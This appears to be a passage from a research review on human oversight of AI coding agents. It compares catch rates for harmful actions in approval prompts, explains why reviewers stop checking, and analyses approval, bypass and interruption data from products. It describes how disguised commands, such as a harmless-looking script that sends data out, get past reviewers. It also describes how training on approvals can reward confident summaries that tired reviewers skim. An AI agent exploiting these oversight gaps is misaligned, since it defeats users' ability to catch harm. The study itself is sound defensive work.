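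Each volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless proposals, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Interface | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
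| Consent Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the further gain from organising it is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the log and the Ledger was 7.9 percentage points in the Ledger's favour, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The Ledger gave no advantage for violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either interface. The study had only 20 people per interface and no preregistered analysis, so it is stronger evidence that a prompt's content matters than that either of the two richest designs is better.

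The better interfaces also had drawbacks that would matter more in ordinary use. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and reviewers behave as they did in the experiment. Replacing the short description with the Ledger would stop about 31 more harmful actions. Reviewers would also deny about 580 more harmless actions and spend another 47 hours reading. Real users would probably not keep this up for long, so the Ledger's catch rate would likely fall.

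The experimenters also made sure the sentence above the buttons was correct. In a product, software would have to work out the combined effect of the agent's actions, and in a separate test the researchers' own monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%). If reviewers caught only 45% of the violations the monitor missed, as they did with the short description, the overall catch rate would be about 72% instead of 76%. It could be lower still if people came to trust the summary and stopped looking for problems it didn't mention.

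Reviewers may not read the information that would reveal a harmful action. In the browser game, players most often missed "npm run analyze", a harmless-looking command that runs a script stored in the project. The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that this script sent data to an outside server, but Wauters found that 64.7% of players approved the command. Players missed the three commands disguised in this way 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

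### Checking finished code

All these reviewers could stop an action before it ran. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) instead studied people who check an agent's work afterwards. They gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each and had a coding agent write the solutions. Two of the six solutions were correct, two failed the automatic checks, and two passed them despite a "silent" defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them from a customer's total. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

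The programmers found and repaired 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases (79%), they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so asking reviewers how sure they are would be a poor way to estimate their catch rate.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer went beyond the compulsory automatic checks, usually by running examples or asking the agent about the code, so many of these people would look diligent in a log of reviewers' activity. In 23 cases, the checks were too general to target any particular risk, such as when the programmer just reran the supplied example. Only 35 cases produced evidence that exposed the defect, and in five of those the programmer didn't understand what it meant.

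Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The longer average includes time spent fixing the bug, so the difference doesn't show that more time would have helped programmers who missed it.

Participants seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct solution came in between. Only six people faced a silent defect after an intervening correct solution, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. Over the whole experiment, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure.

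The change between the two halves of the session was clearer. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Practice may explain part of this. But one participant recalled checking more thoroughly after concluding from the results that "there might be a trap in the questions", a reason for caution that users of an ordinary product don't have.

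### From catch rates to correction factors

The results of the first three studies can be converted directly into correction factors using 1/(1 − c). The fourth study's results can't, because participants had to repair the code instead of denying an action, and because a wrong total in an unreleased program hasn't yet caused any damage.

| Study and condition | Share of requests that were harmful | Catch rate | Correction factor |
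|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all testers | One per session | 13.6% | 1.16 |
| Anthropic, early in a session | One per session | about 17% | 1.20 |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more requests | One per session | about 5% | 1.05 |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 39% | 59.6% | 2.5 |
| Yan, model-screened requests | 70% | 53.9% | 2.2 |
| Yan, standing rules | 52% | 39.6% | 1.7 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45.0% | 1.8 |
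| Hossain and colleagues, exact details | 50% | 56.7% | 2.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues, instructions and log | 50% | 67.5% | 3.1 |
| Hossain and colleagues, Consent Ledger | 50% | 75.8% | 4.1 |

(The catch rate for standing rules includes actions that a rule blocked automatically.)

Suppose a team has counted 20 incidents. If its reviewers caught harmful actions at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, the agent proposed about 23 of them. If they caught them at the same rate as the people who reviewed every action in Yan's study, it proposed about 50, and at the rate of the Consent Ledger's users, about 83.

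Sampling error matters more for the higher estimates. Allowing for it, the factor is between about 1.13 and 1.19 in Anthropic's study and between about 3.1 and 6.1 in the Consent Ledger. The second range treats all 120 decisions as independent, but each person made six of them, so the real range is probably wider.

Everyone in these studies except Yan's standing-rules group received an approval request for every harmful action, so the factors would be lower in a product whose allow rules let some of those actions through without a request.

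### Why the rates differ so much

In each study, some harmful actions were much easier to catch than others. Participants in Yan's study were more than six times as likely to deny the public post as the phone call. The programmers resolved 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in a task where the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes. An average catch rate therefore depends on which harmful actions the researchers included.

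Obviousness can't explain the differences between studies, though, because Anthropic's commands were supposed to be the most obvious and its testers caught the fewest. Expertise can't explain them either, since people recruited as developers did far worse than Yan's participants from outside the software industry. Expertise did seem to help among people doing the same tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues report that beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. But expertise doesn't always help. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed, and experts did worse in some scenarios.

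The share of harmful requests is a more promising explanation. Anthropic's testers saw one harmful request in a whole session, while 39% to 70% of the requests in the other approval studies were harmful. A person who has already seen several suspicious requests knows what the exercise is about. Yan's participants and the volunteers in the Ledger study also had nothing to do but review, whereas Anthropic's testers were in the middle of a coding session.

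No experiment has yet isolated this effect by varying only how common harmful actions are, though Hossain and colleagues recommend this for future work. Yan's first two groups come closest. The share of harmful actions rose from 39% to 70% without any improvement in blocking. Both shares are far higher than most users of a real agent would encounter, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when the share falls from 39% to one in a thousand.

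Higher stakes may also make reviewers more careful, but these studies provide little evidence of how much. None of the reviewers could lose their own money, files or job. One programmer in the *Looks Fine to Me* study said the tasks "felt low stakes" and so hadn't seemed worth as much effort. People protecting their own projects might catch considerably more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

These numbers are also hard to apply elsewhere because they depend on how harm is defined. Experimenters decide in advance which actions count as harmful, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports that people labelling 125 agent actions agreed only moderately about risk. Their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two teams with equally careful reviewers could therefore get different catch rates because they disagree about which actions should have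 been denied.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises much of the wider research on oversight for relying on artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. Each of these studies differs from typical use of a coding agent in an important way. In Anthropic's, harmful requests were rare and interrupted other work, as in ordinary use, but the testers had nothing of their own to lose. The Ledger study included harm that was hard to see from the request alone, but such harm was as common as harmless work. Yan's participants weren't programmers and read plain descriptions instead of commands. A developer choosing among the factors of 1.16, 2.5 and 4.1 would be guessing which of these differences matters most.

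Planted actions may also be easier to catch than an agent's own mistakes. The dangerous command in Anthropic's study replaced the text of an unrelated request, so nothing in the session led up to it. When an agent misunderstands "clean up old branches", the command it proposes resembles what the user asked for. The user expects a command that deletes branches and has to notice that this one would delete them from the shared server. But the user also knows which branches they meant, which a hired tester in an unfamiliar project would not. Real reviewers could therefore do better or worse than those in the experiments, even when shown the same prompt.

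## Why reviewers stop checking

Researchers and product makers often blame missed harm on approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as approval requests accumulate, but the term doesn't explain why scrutiny declines. Repetition can turn approval into a reflex, but people also trust automated systems too readily, overlook things that almost never happen, and approve requests that leave out information they need. These causes often occur together, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Asking for approval less often won't help, for instance, if the prompt still doesn't show what a command will do.

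### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that recurs without consequence. A programmer probably reads an agent's first request with some care. After two hundred requests with no bad results, the same programmer may approve a command before reading it.

Security researchers worried about this in web browsers long before AI agents existed. A browser shows an SSL warning when it can't confirm that its connection to a site is secure. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) observed more than 25 million security warnings during ordinary use of Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's SSL warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of SSL warnings, according to WeLiveSecurity's *warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013).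 Both SSL rates are lower than the figure of more than 90% that Wang and colleagues use when they liken agent approval to clicking through SSL warnings.

The researchers said Chrome's click-through rate could mean either that users were ignoring valid warnings or that the browser was annoying them with invalid ones and possibly causing fatigue. The rate alone isn't enough to tell which. The wide range of rates suggests that design and context matter as well as repetition. After Google redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

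The habit of approving can also carry over from one prompt to another. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Böhme and Köpsell, which found that people accept consent dialogs with little thought when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. A coding agent's request to delete a shared branch looks much like its request to run a test.

Agent users also describe habituation. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues about being quite concerned about permissions at first, but said "I stopped caring" after a run of similar requests. In their survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with habituation but doesn't prove it.

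### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it independently. It can affect even a user's first approval, when they accept an agent's proposal because the agent seems to know more about the command than they do.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of how people work with automated aids. They describe two kinds of error that people make when an aid is imperfect: errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't point it out. A reviewer who approves a harmful command makes an error of commission, while one who fails to interrupt an agent because the product displayed no warning makes an error of omission.

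Both experts and beginners made these errors, and so did both individuals and teams. The review concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. It also found that complacency, or poor monitoring of an automated system, arises when other tasks compete for people's attention. Programmers often get approval prompts under those conditions, because they have usually turned to something else while the agent works. The review predates language models, so it doesn't show how strong either effect is with agents.

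Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI before running their programming experiment. One had checked the system's work at first but stopped after deciding that it was doing a good job. Another would check only a few functions before moving on, and a third scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

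### Rare targets

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it seldom appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures of objects, a task a little like screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers gave up searching sooner.

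People are more likely to miss a signal the rarer it is and the longer they have been monitoring for it, according to research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which tests whether language models also overlook rare failures.

Reviewers are partly right to approve more readily when harmful commands are rare. Suppose a command looks a bit suspicious, and a harmful command is 20 times as likely to look that way as a harmless one. If half of all commands are harmful, the odds are 20 to 1 that this one is, and the reviewer should deny it. If one command in a thousand is harmful, the odds are about 50 to 1 that this one is harmless, and denying it makes sense only if the harm would be more than about 50 times as bad as a needless denial. A reviewer who approves this command in daily work but would deny it in an experiment full of planted attacks may be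 equally attentive in both.

The approval experiments described earlier fit this pattern but can't confirm it.

### Missing information

Closer reading doesn't help if the prompt leaves out the fact that makes an action harmful. Android phones used to list an app's permissions on a screen before installing it. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during installation, and only 3% of survey respondents could answer all three questions about what permissions meant. Many who did read the screen would therefore have misjudged it.

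Agents' prompts can be even harder to understand. Some leave out the contents of a script that a command would run, and others show a command that few people could decipher. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex proposed a dense line of chained commands and offered to stop asking about "sed", a program that can edit any text file the user can edit. A user who accepted that offer to avoid reading another such line would also have let Codex make later edits with sed, including to other files, without asking.

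In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw only a short description of each action got 57.1% of the comprehension questions right, compared with 81.7% for users of the Consent Ledger. But the Ledger users also reported a higher workload, averaging 43 on a standard questionnaire compared with 27, so a prompt that gives reviewers the missing information may tire them faster.

### What users report

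The survey by Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers, so the percentages overlap.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. That is hard to reconcile with fewer than half reading requests carefully, unless many people count a glance at the file name as close attention. And 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. All these figures probably make respondents look more diligent than they were, because they were describing their own behavior. They also may not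 represent agent users in general, since the researchers recruited them partly through professional contacts and online forums.

In the interviews, practitioners also described time pressure, which none of the four causes covers. One practitioner with three hours to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything", and planned to test the result and ship it. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

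Some people choose not to check, and others don't notice that they have stopped. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed one user who knew they weren't checking and called it a problem of discipline. Another said they might not realise it when really busy, and a third realised only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Surveys will miss many of the lapses that people don't notice.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from GitHub. They comprise 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had caused no visible harm. User review was a contributing factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, so at least six involved both.

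So in most of those 105 cases, the user had stopped receiving requests. The study has no category for users who received a clear request and approved it without reading, so it doesn't measure how often that happens.

### The cost of reading every request

Reading takes time, and sometimes that time is worth more than the harm reading would prevent. Inattention is therefore not always a failing, although one user blamed it on a lack of discipline.

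In an invented but plausible example, a developer receives 10,000 requests in a year. Reading one properly takes 20 seconds longer than approving it blindly. At $90 an hour, that is 50 cents per request, or $5,000 for the year. Ten of the requests are harmful, and each would cost $200 to put right. Careful reading catches eight of them and saves $1,600, so the developer would be $3,400 better off approving everything blindly.

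If one harmful action in a hundred destroys something irreplaceable, at a cost of $100,000, the developer can expect such a loss only once every ten years on average, but that still amounts to $10,000 a year. With the same 80% catch rate, reading now prevents about $9,600 of expected loss a year, well above the $5,000 it costs.

| Policy | Cost of reading | Expected loss prevented | Net benefit |
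|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything, all harm repairable | $5,000 | $1,600 | −$3,400 |
| Read everything, rare irreversible loss possible | $5,000 | $9,600 | $4,600 |
| Read only the riskiest 5%, same possible loss | $250 | $8,000 | $7,750 |

The developer is unlikely to learn this from experience. In about nine years out of ten no irreversible loss occurs, so reading seems to have been a waste of time. Colleagues who share their experiences will mostly agree. The rare loss may also fall on somebody else, as when an agent deletes branches that a whole team shares. In that case, even a developer who estimates the risk correctly has too little reason to read.

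Among the reports with a known outcome in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 40% involved data or secrets that the user could not fully recover. The share among all agent mistakes is surely lower, since people are more likely to report a disaster than a file they quickly restored.

The best policy in the table is to read selectively. Its figures assume that the riskiest 5% of requests include every irreversible loss, and that the developer can identify those requests. Many people already try to do this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Anthropic's users haven't simply stopped saying no, since they reject 39% of plans, though only 3% of individual requests.

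Selective reading fails when a dangerous action looks routine, such as running a script whose name doesn't reveal what it does. Reading everything is also less worthwhile when prompts describe actions poorly. If careful reading caught only 45% of harmful actions, the catch rate with the short descriptions used by Hossain and colleagues, it would prevent about $5,400 of expected loss for $5,000 worth of time. It is therefore often reasonable to approve a request without reading it if it only lists files or if nobody could judge it from the prompt. Approving a readable command that would erase irreplaceable work is much harder to defend.

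### Earned trust or habit

As people gain experience with agents, more of them turn on automatic approval. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic interpreted this as growing trust and noted that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving.

Why reviewers approve requests matters for products that learn from their users' decisions. If approvals reflect considered preferences, software can reasonably grant similar requests in future, but if they reflect fatigue, it would turn reviewers' lapses into permanent permissions.

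The survey offers some support for both sides. A third of respondents had become less careful over time, and 57.0% said they were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or vendor from experience or reputation. Anthropic says that manually approving requests one at a time can become habitual, and cites an approval rate of 97%. That rate is weak evidence either way, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all of them were harmless.

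*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to separate trust from habit in reviews of finished code. It analyzed 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller either.

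The paper favours habituation as the explanation. It argues that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect as closely as before, so their comments shouldn't decline. This argument is not very convincing, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and the paper acknowledges that it has no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. It finds that a reviewer's experience predicts approval better than the calendar date does. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and half of these reviewers had completed 17 reviews or fewer, which leaves little data for separating the effect of experience from that of time.

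A follow-up study makes simple habituation a less likely explanation. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) analysed about 10,000 comments by the same reviewers and found no steady decline in their vocabulary, technical detail or usefulness to the programmer. The average comment length also stayed at about 17.5 words. Reviewers may have stopped looking at some pull requests and examined the rest as thoroughly as before, or they may have found fewer faults.

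Trust can also be mistaken even when it rests on long experience. A reviewer who approves a harmful action and never notices the damage will remember it as a success. If a reviewer catches few errors and the agent's mistakes are hard to see, the reviewer may come to trust the agent because its mistakes go unnoticed, which also keeps its incident count low.

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to follow the same users over months and show them actions known to be harmful while the agent's quality stayed constant. If the users still caught those actions after moving to lighter review, that would suggest their trust in the agent was earned.

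### How agent design affects reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents, as companies currently build them, wear down the abilities that oversight requires, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They reject the idea that reviewers are mainly at fault. An agent's user has to pursue a goal while also judging permissions, following a multi-step plan and foreseeing side effects. The agent produces text and actions faster than anyone can review them. Wang and colleagues note that a single task, such as reorganising a program's login code, can trigger dozens of requests.

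Over time, people who leave work to an agent may lose the skill to judge that work. In 1983, the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare times it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate agents partly on users' reactions, including approvals. A tired reviewer approves a confident summary that is easy to skim, the developer counts the approval as a success, and training then makes such summaries more likely. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever developers treat approval as a sign of careful judgment.

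Their remedies include changes to the product and to the organisation that uses it:

- A product can ask users to record their own view before they see the agent's, or to name the assumption behind an approval. It can also group related actions for review, leave routine checks to software, and hold back consequential actions until the user has verified them.
- An employer can schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have people practise the work without AI, and stop rewarding sheer output.
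- Either can look for signs of fading attention, such as review times that don't increase when the work gets more complex. They can also plant known errors, called canaries, to see whether reviewers notice.

This is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and support for these proposals is uneven. The Consent Ledger study provides evidence that prompts can improve review, though its richer prompts also took longer to read. Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught more silent defects after learning how they had done on earlier tasks, which suggests that feedback from canaries could help, at least for a while. Grouping requests has less support, since Yan's participants did no better when a model had removed many of the routine requests. Training seems unlikely to cure automation bias, given Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusions, but it might still teach people to recognize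 a dangerous command.

Review times are also easy to misread. In *Habituation at the Gate*, the median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because work was queuing. Mitchell and colleagues recognise that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people will game any measure their employer rewards. They also cite evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

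Critics might argue that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise one step of a plan already under way. That makes the task harder but doesn't show that people can't learn it. The evidence that agents erode reviewers' skills is still mostly indirect, drawn from older forms of automation, studies of AI-assisted writing and users' own accounts. There is a stronger case that current products make review needlessly difficult. Michael and Roesner (2026) found in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that commercial agents often leave users to choose between answering a stream of requests and handing decisions to an automated reviewer over which they have little or no control.

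### Catch rates within a single log

All these causes make the catch rate vary within one log, depending on who was reviewing, how long they had been reviewing, how rushed they were, and whether the prompt revealed the danger. The approval rate may not reflect any of this variation. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes two ways habituation can change a decision aid's effect. People may follow its advice more or less often, or equally often but in different cases.

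Under the second possibility, a reviewer might deny 300 of 10,000 requests in January and again in June, with ten harmful requests each month. The reviewer denies eight of the harmful requests in January but only two in June. The approval rate in the log is 97% in both months, but the correction factor falls from 5 to 1.25.

Averaging reviewers' catch rates doesn't give an accurate count of the harmful actions an agent proposed. Suppose a team has 20 incidents in which reviewers approved a harmful action. Ten happened in the mornings, when reviewers catch 80% of harmful actions, and ten in the late evenings, when they catch 10%. The agent therefore proposed about 50 harmful actions in the mornings and 11 in the evenings, or 61 in total. Using the average catch rate of 45% for all 20 incidents would give only 36, and using the morning rate would give 100.

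To get the right total, the team needs a separate catch rate for each situation. Estimating one rate to within about ten percentage points can take around 100 known harmful actions. Five reviewers, two times of day and four types of action make 40 combinations, so the team would need about 4,000 known harmful actions.

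## What approval records from deployed products show

Few teams have 4,000 known harmful actions, but the companies that make agents have very large numbers of approval decisions. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its permission requests, and by August it put the figure at 97%. Giri and Raina report in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026) that users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approved 97.1% of requests in a one-week sample of command-line sessions.

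Both companies published these figures in articles about an automated reviewer, where a high approval rate helps the case for replacing human reviewers. People probably do approve too readily, but an approval rate can't prove this, because it depends on the agent as well as the reviewer.

### Three reviewers with the same approval rate

Let p and c be the raw error rate and the catch rate among the requests that a user answers, and let f be the share of the harmless ones that the user denies. Then:

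denial rate = pc + (1 − p)f

Claude Code's approval rate is 97%, so its denial rate is 3%. Three hypothetical reviewers each answer 10,000 requests and deny 300 of them.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests | Harmful, denied | Harmless, denied | Harmful, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Distracted | 400 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Fussy | 10 | 2 | 298 | 8 |

The agents' raw error rates are 3%, 4% and 0.1%. Without an approval step, the careful reviewer's agent would carry out 300 harmful actions instead of none, while the fussy reviewer's agent would carry out 10 instead of 8. So an approval step with a 97% approval rate may be essential or may achieve almost nothing.

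The denial rate and an incident count still aren't enough to determine the raw error rate, because they give two equations for three unknowns. Suppose the incident count implies a screened error rate of 0.1%. If the user denies 1% of harmless requests, the catch rate is 95% and the raw error rate is 2.1%. If the user denies 3% of harmless requests, the catch rate is only 3% and the raw error rate is barely above 0.1%.

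Neither company reports f. It was fairly high in the approval experiments. People denied 6% of the necessary actions in Yan's study when they reviewed every action, and 8% to 14% of the harmless ones in the study by Hossain and colleagues. In Claude Code, f can't be much more than 3%, because only 3% of all requests are denied. People at work are evidently much less willing to deny requests than people in the experiments, where harmful requests were common. This is a reason to doubt that the experiments' catch rates apply at work, since people who rarely deny anything will probably deny fewer harmful requests too.

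An average can also hide large differences between users. If ten people answer the same number of requests, and nine approve everything while one denies 30%, their combined denial rate is 3%. In the browser game that Wauters analysed, 7% of players approved every prompt, although about a third of the commands were threats.

### Why the rate may have risen

Between the two Anthropic reports, denials fell from 7% of requests to 3%. The agent may have improved, or users may have become less careful or stopped denying harmless commands they simply didn't like. The mix of users and requests may also have changed. Neither report describes the sample or period behind its figure, so the two figures may not be comparable.

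The spread of allow rules would have lowered the approval rate. Suppose users deny 70 of 1,000 requests, then write rules that automatically allow 500 harmless commands they always approve. They now deny 70 of 500 requests, and the approval rate drops from 93% to 86% even though the agent and the reviewers haven't changed. Allow rules were becoming more common in the months when the reported rate rose, so if the figures are comparable, something else raised the rate by more than the rules lowered it.

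The approval rate can also change when reviewers turn off requests. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who clicked through repeated prompts without looking at them closely, and another who sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions. Clicking through prompts raises the approval rate, but sessions without requests aren't counted in it. If many people who click through everything turned off their requests, the approval rate could fall without anyone reading more carefully.

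### Why people reject so many plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Anthropic cites the contrast as evidence that users scrutinise plans more. That may be true, but users who reject a plan, unlike those who deny a command, are usually asking for another draft. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists two forms of yes and "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell the agent what to change. If users eventually approved every plan, a 39% rejection rate would mean about two rejected drafts for every three approved plans, which would be consistent with ordinary editing.

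A plan also contains many decisions, and the user may object to any of them. If each decision had the same 3% chance of an objection as a single request, and the objections were independent, a plan with 16 decisions would draw at least one objection 39% of the time (1 − 0.97^16). So the whole gap could arise even if users read plans and single requests equally carefully. Attention probably plays a part too, since a plan is in ordinary prose and arrives before the user has turned to something else.

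### Actions without a request

In the Kiro sample, the agent asked for permission before only 15.8% of its tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as reading a file or running a command). For every 10,000 tool calls, users saw about 1,580 requests and denied about 46. The 97.1% approval rate therefore covers less than a sixth of the agent's tool calls. In addition, 13.4% of sessions began with the trust-all-tools setting, which turns requests off.

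Claude Code's users have also turned off many of its approval requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

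Many of the allow rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code the agent gives it. An interpreter rule permits almost as much as a rule allowing any command, because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. It is unclear from the article whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent more or less free use of the computer if the percentages are of all active users, and about half did if they are only of users with a rule.

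Sessions without approval requests limit the correction factor. If a quarter of harmful actions happen in bypass mode, even a perfect reviewer of the rest catches only 75% overall, and the factor can't exceed 4. Using Kiro's 13.4% of sessions instead of 25% would give a limit of about 7.5. These limits assume that harmful actions are spread evenly across sessions, which is doubtful. An agent that never stops to ask gets more done per session and has more chances to do damage. But some people bypass permissions only on an isolated machine that holds nothing of value.

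When agents do still ask for approval, users review some kinds of request more closely than others. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action. The share who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. For at least one type of action, 64% did so. The figure was 61% among developers who thoroughly reviewed most or all of the agent's code, compared with 67% among the others. A manager therefore shouldn't assume that developers who review code carefully also catch most bad commands.

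In the survey, developers who granted their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and didn't use more safeguards to make up for it. These are self-reports from people recruited through LinkedIn, referrals and a paid panel, and a survey can't show whether autonomy causes the inattention. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were more careful with four types of action, including destructive commands, so care in reviewing code and care in approving actions aren't entirely separate.

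### Interruption as a second filter

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its agents. New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, used fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to around 9% of turns.

Experience may not fully explain these changes. The curves cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users probably differed from casual ones from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at that time, so many new users may have looked cautious only because they hadn't changed the settings. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

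*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent dataset of almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the final code it wrote. That is close to the rate for Anthropic's new users and well below the 9% for its experienced ones, even though the SWE-chat developers were early adopters.

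Even at the lower rate, people may interrupt agents about as often as they deny requests. The dataset contains roughly nine tool calls per user prompt, so one interruption in every 22 turns is about one per 190 tool calls, while Kiro's users denied about one in 220. The comparison is rough because the products and users differ, but it suggests that a log of permission decisions could leave out around half of the times a person stopped the agent.

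The error rate measured in sessions with automatic approval therefore depends on interruptions as well as on the agent. If i is the share of approved harmful actions that an interruption stops before they do damage, the measured error rate is p(1 − c)(1 − i). Turning off approval sets c to zero, but i remains and may grow.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 harmful actions with manual approval and another 100 with automatic approval. With manual approval, the user denies 20 and interrupts in time to stop 4 of the other 80, so 76 do damage. With automatic approval, the user watches the agent more closely and stops 30 by interrupting, so 70 do damage. The record would make the agent look safer without an approval step. Using 70 as the number of harmful actions it proposed would also undercount them by 30.

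The assumption that interruption stops 30% is probably optimistic, particularly in long turns. The median turn in Anthropic's study lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long. Since i is presumably much higher in short turns than in long ones, a single incident rate for "automatic approval" combines well-supervised work with work that nobody saw until it was finished.

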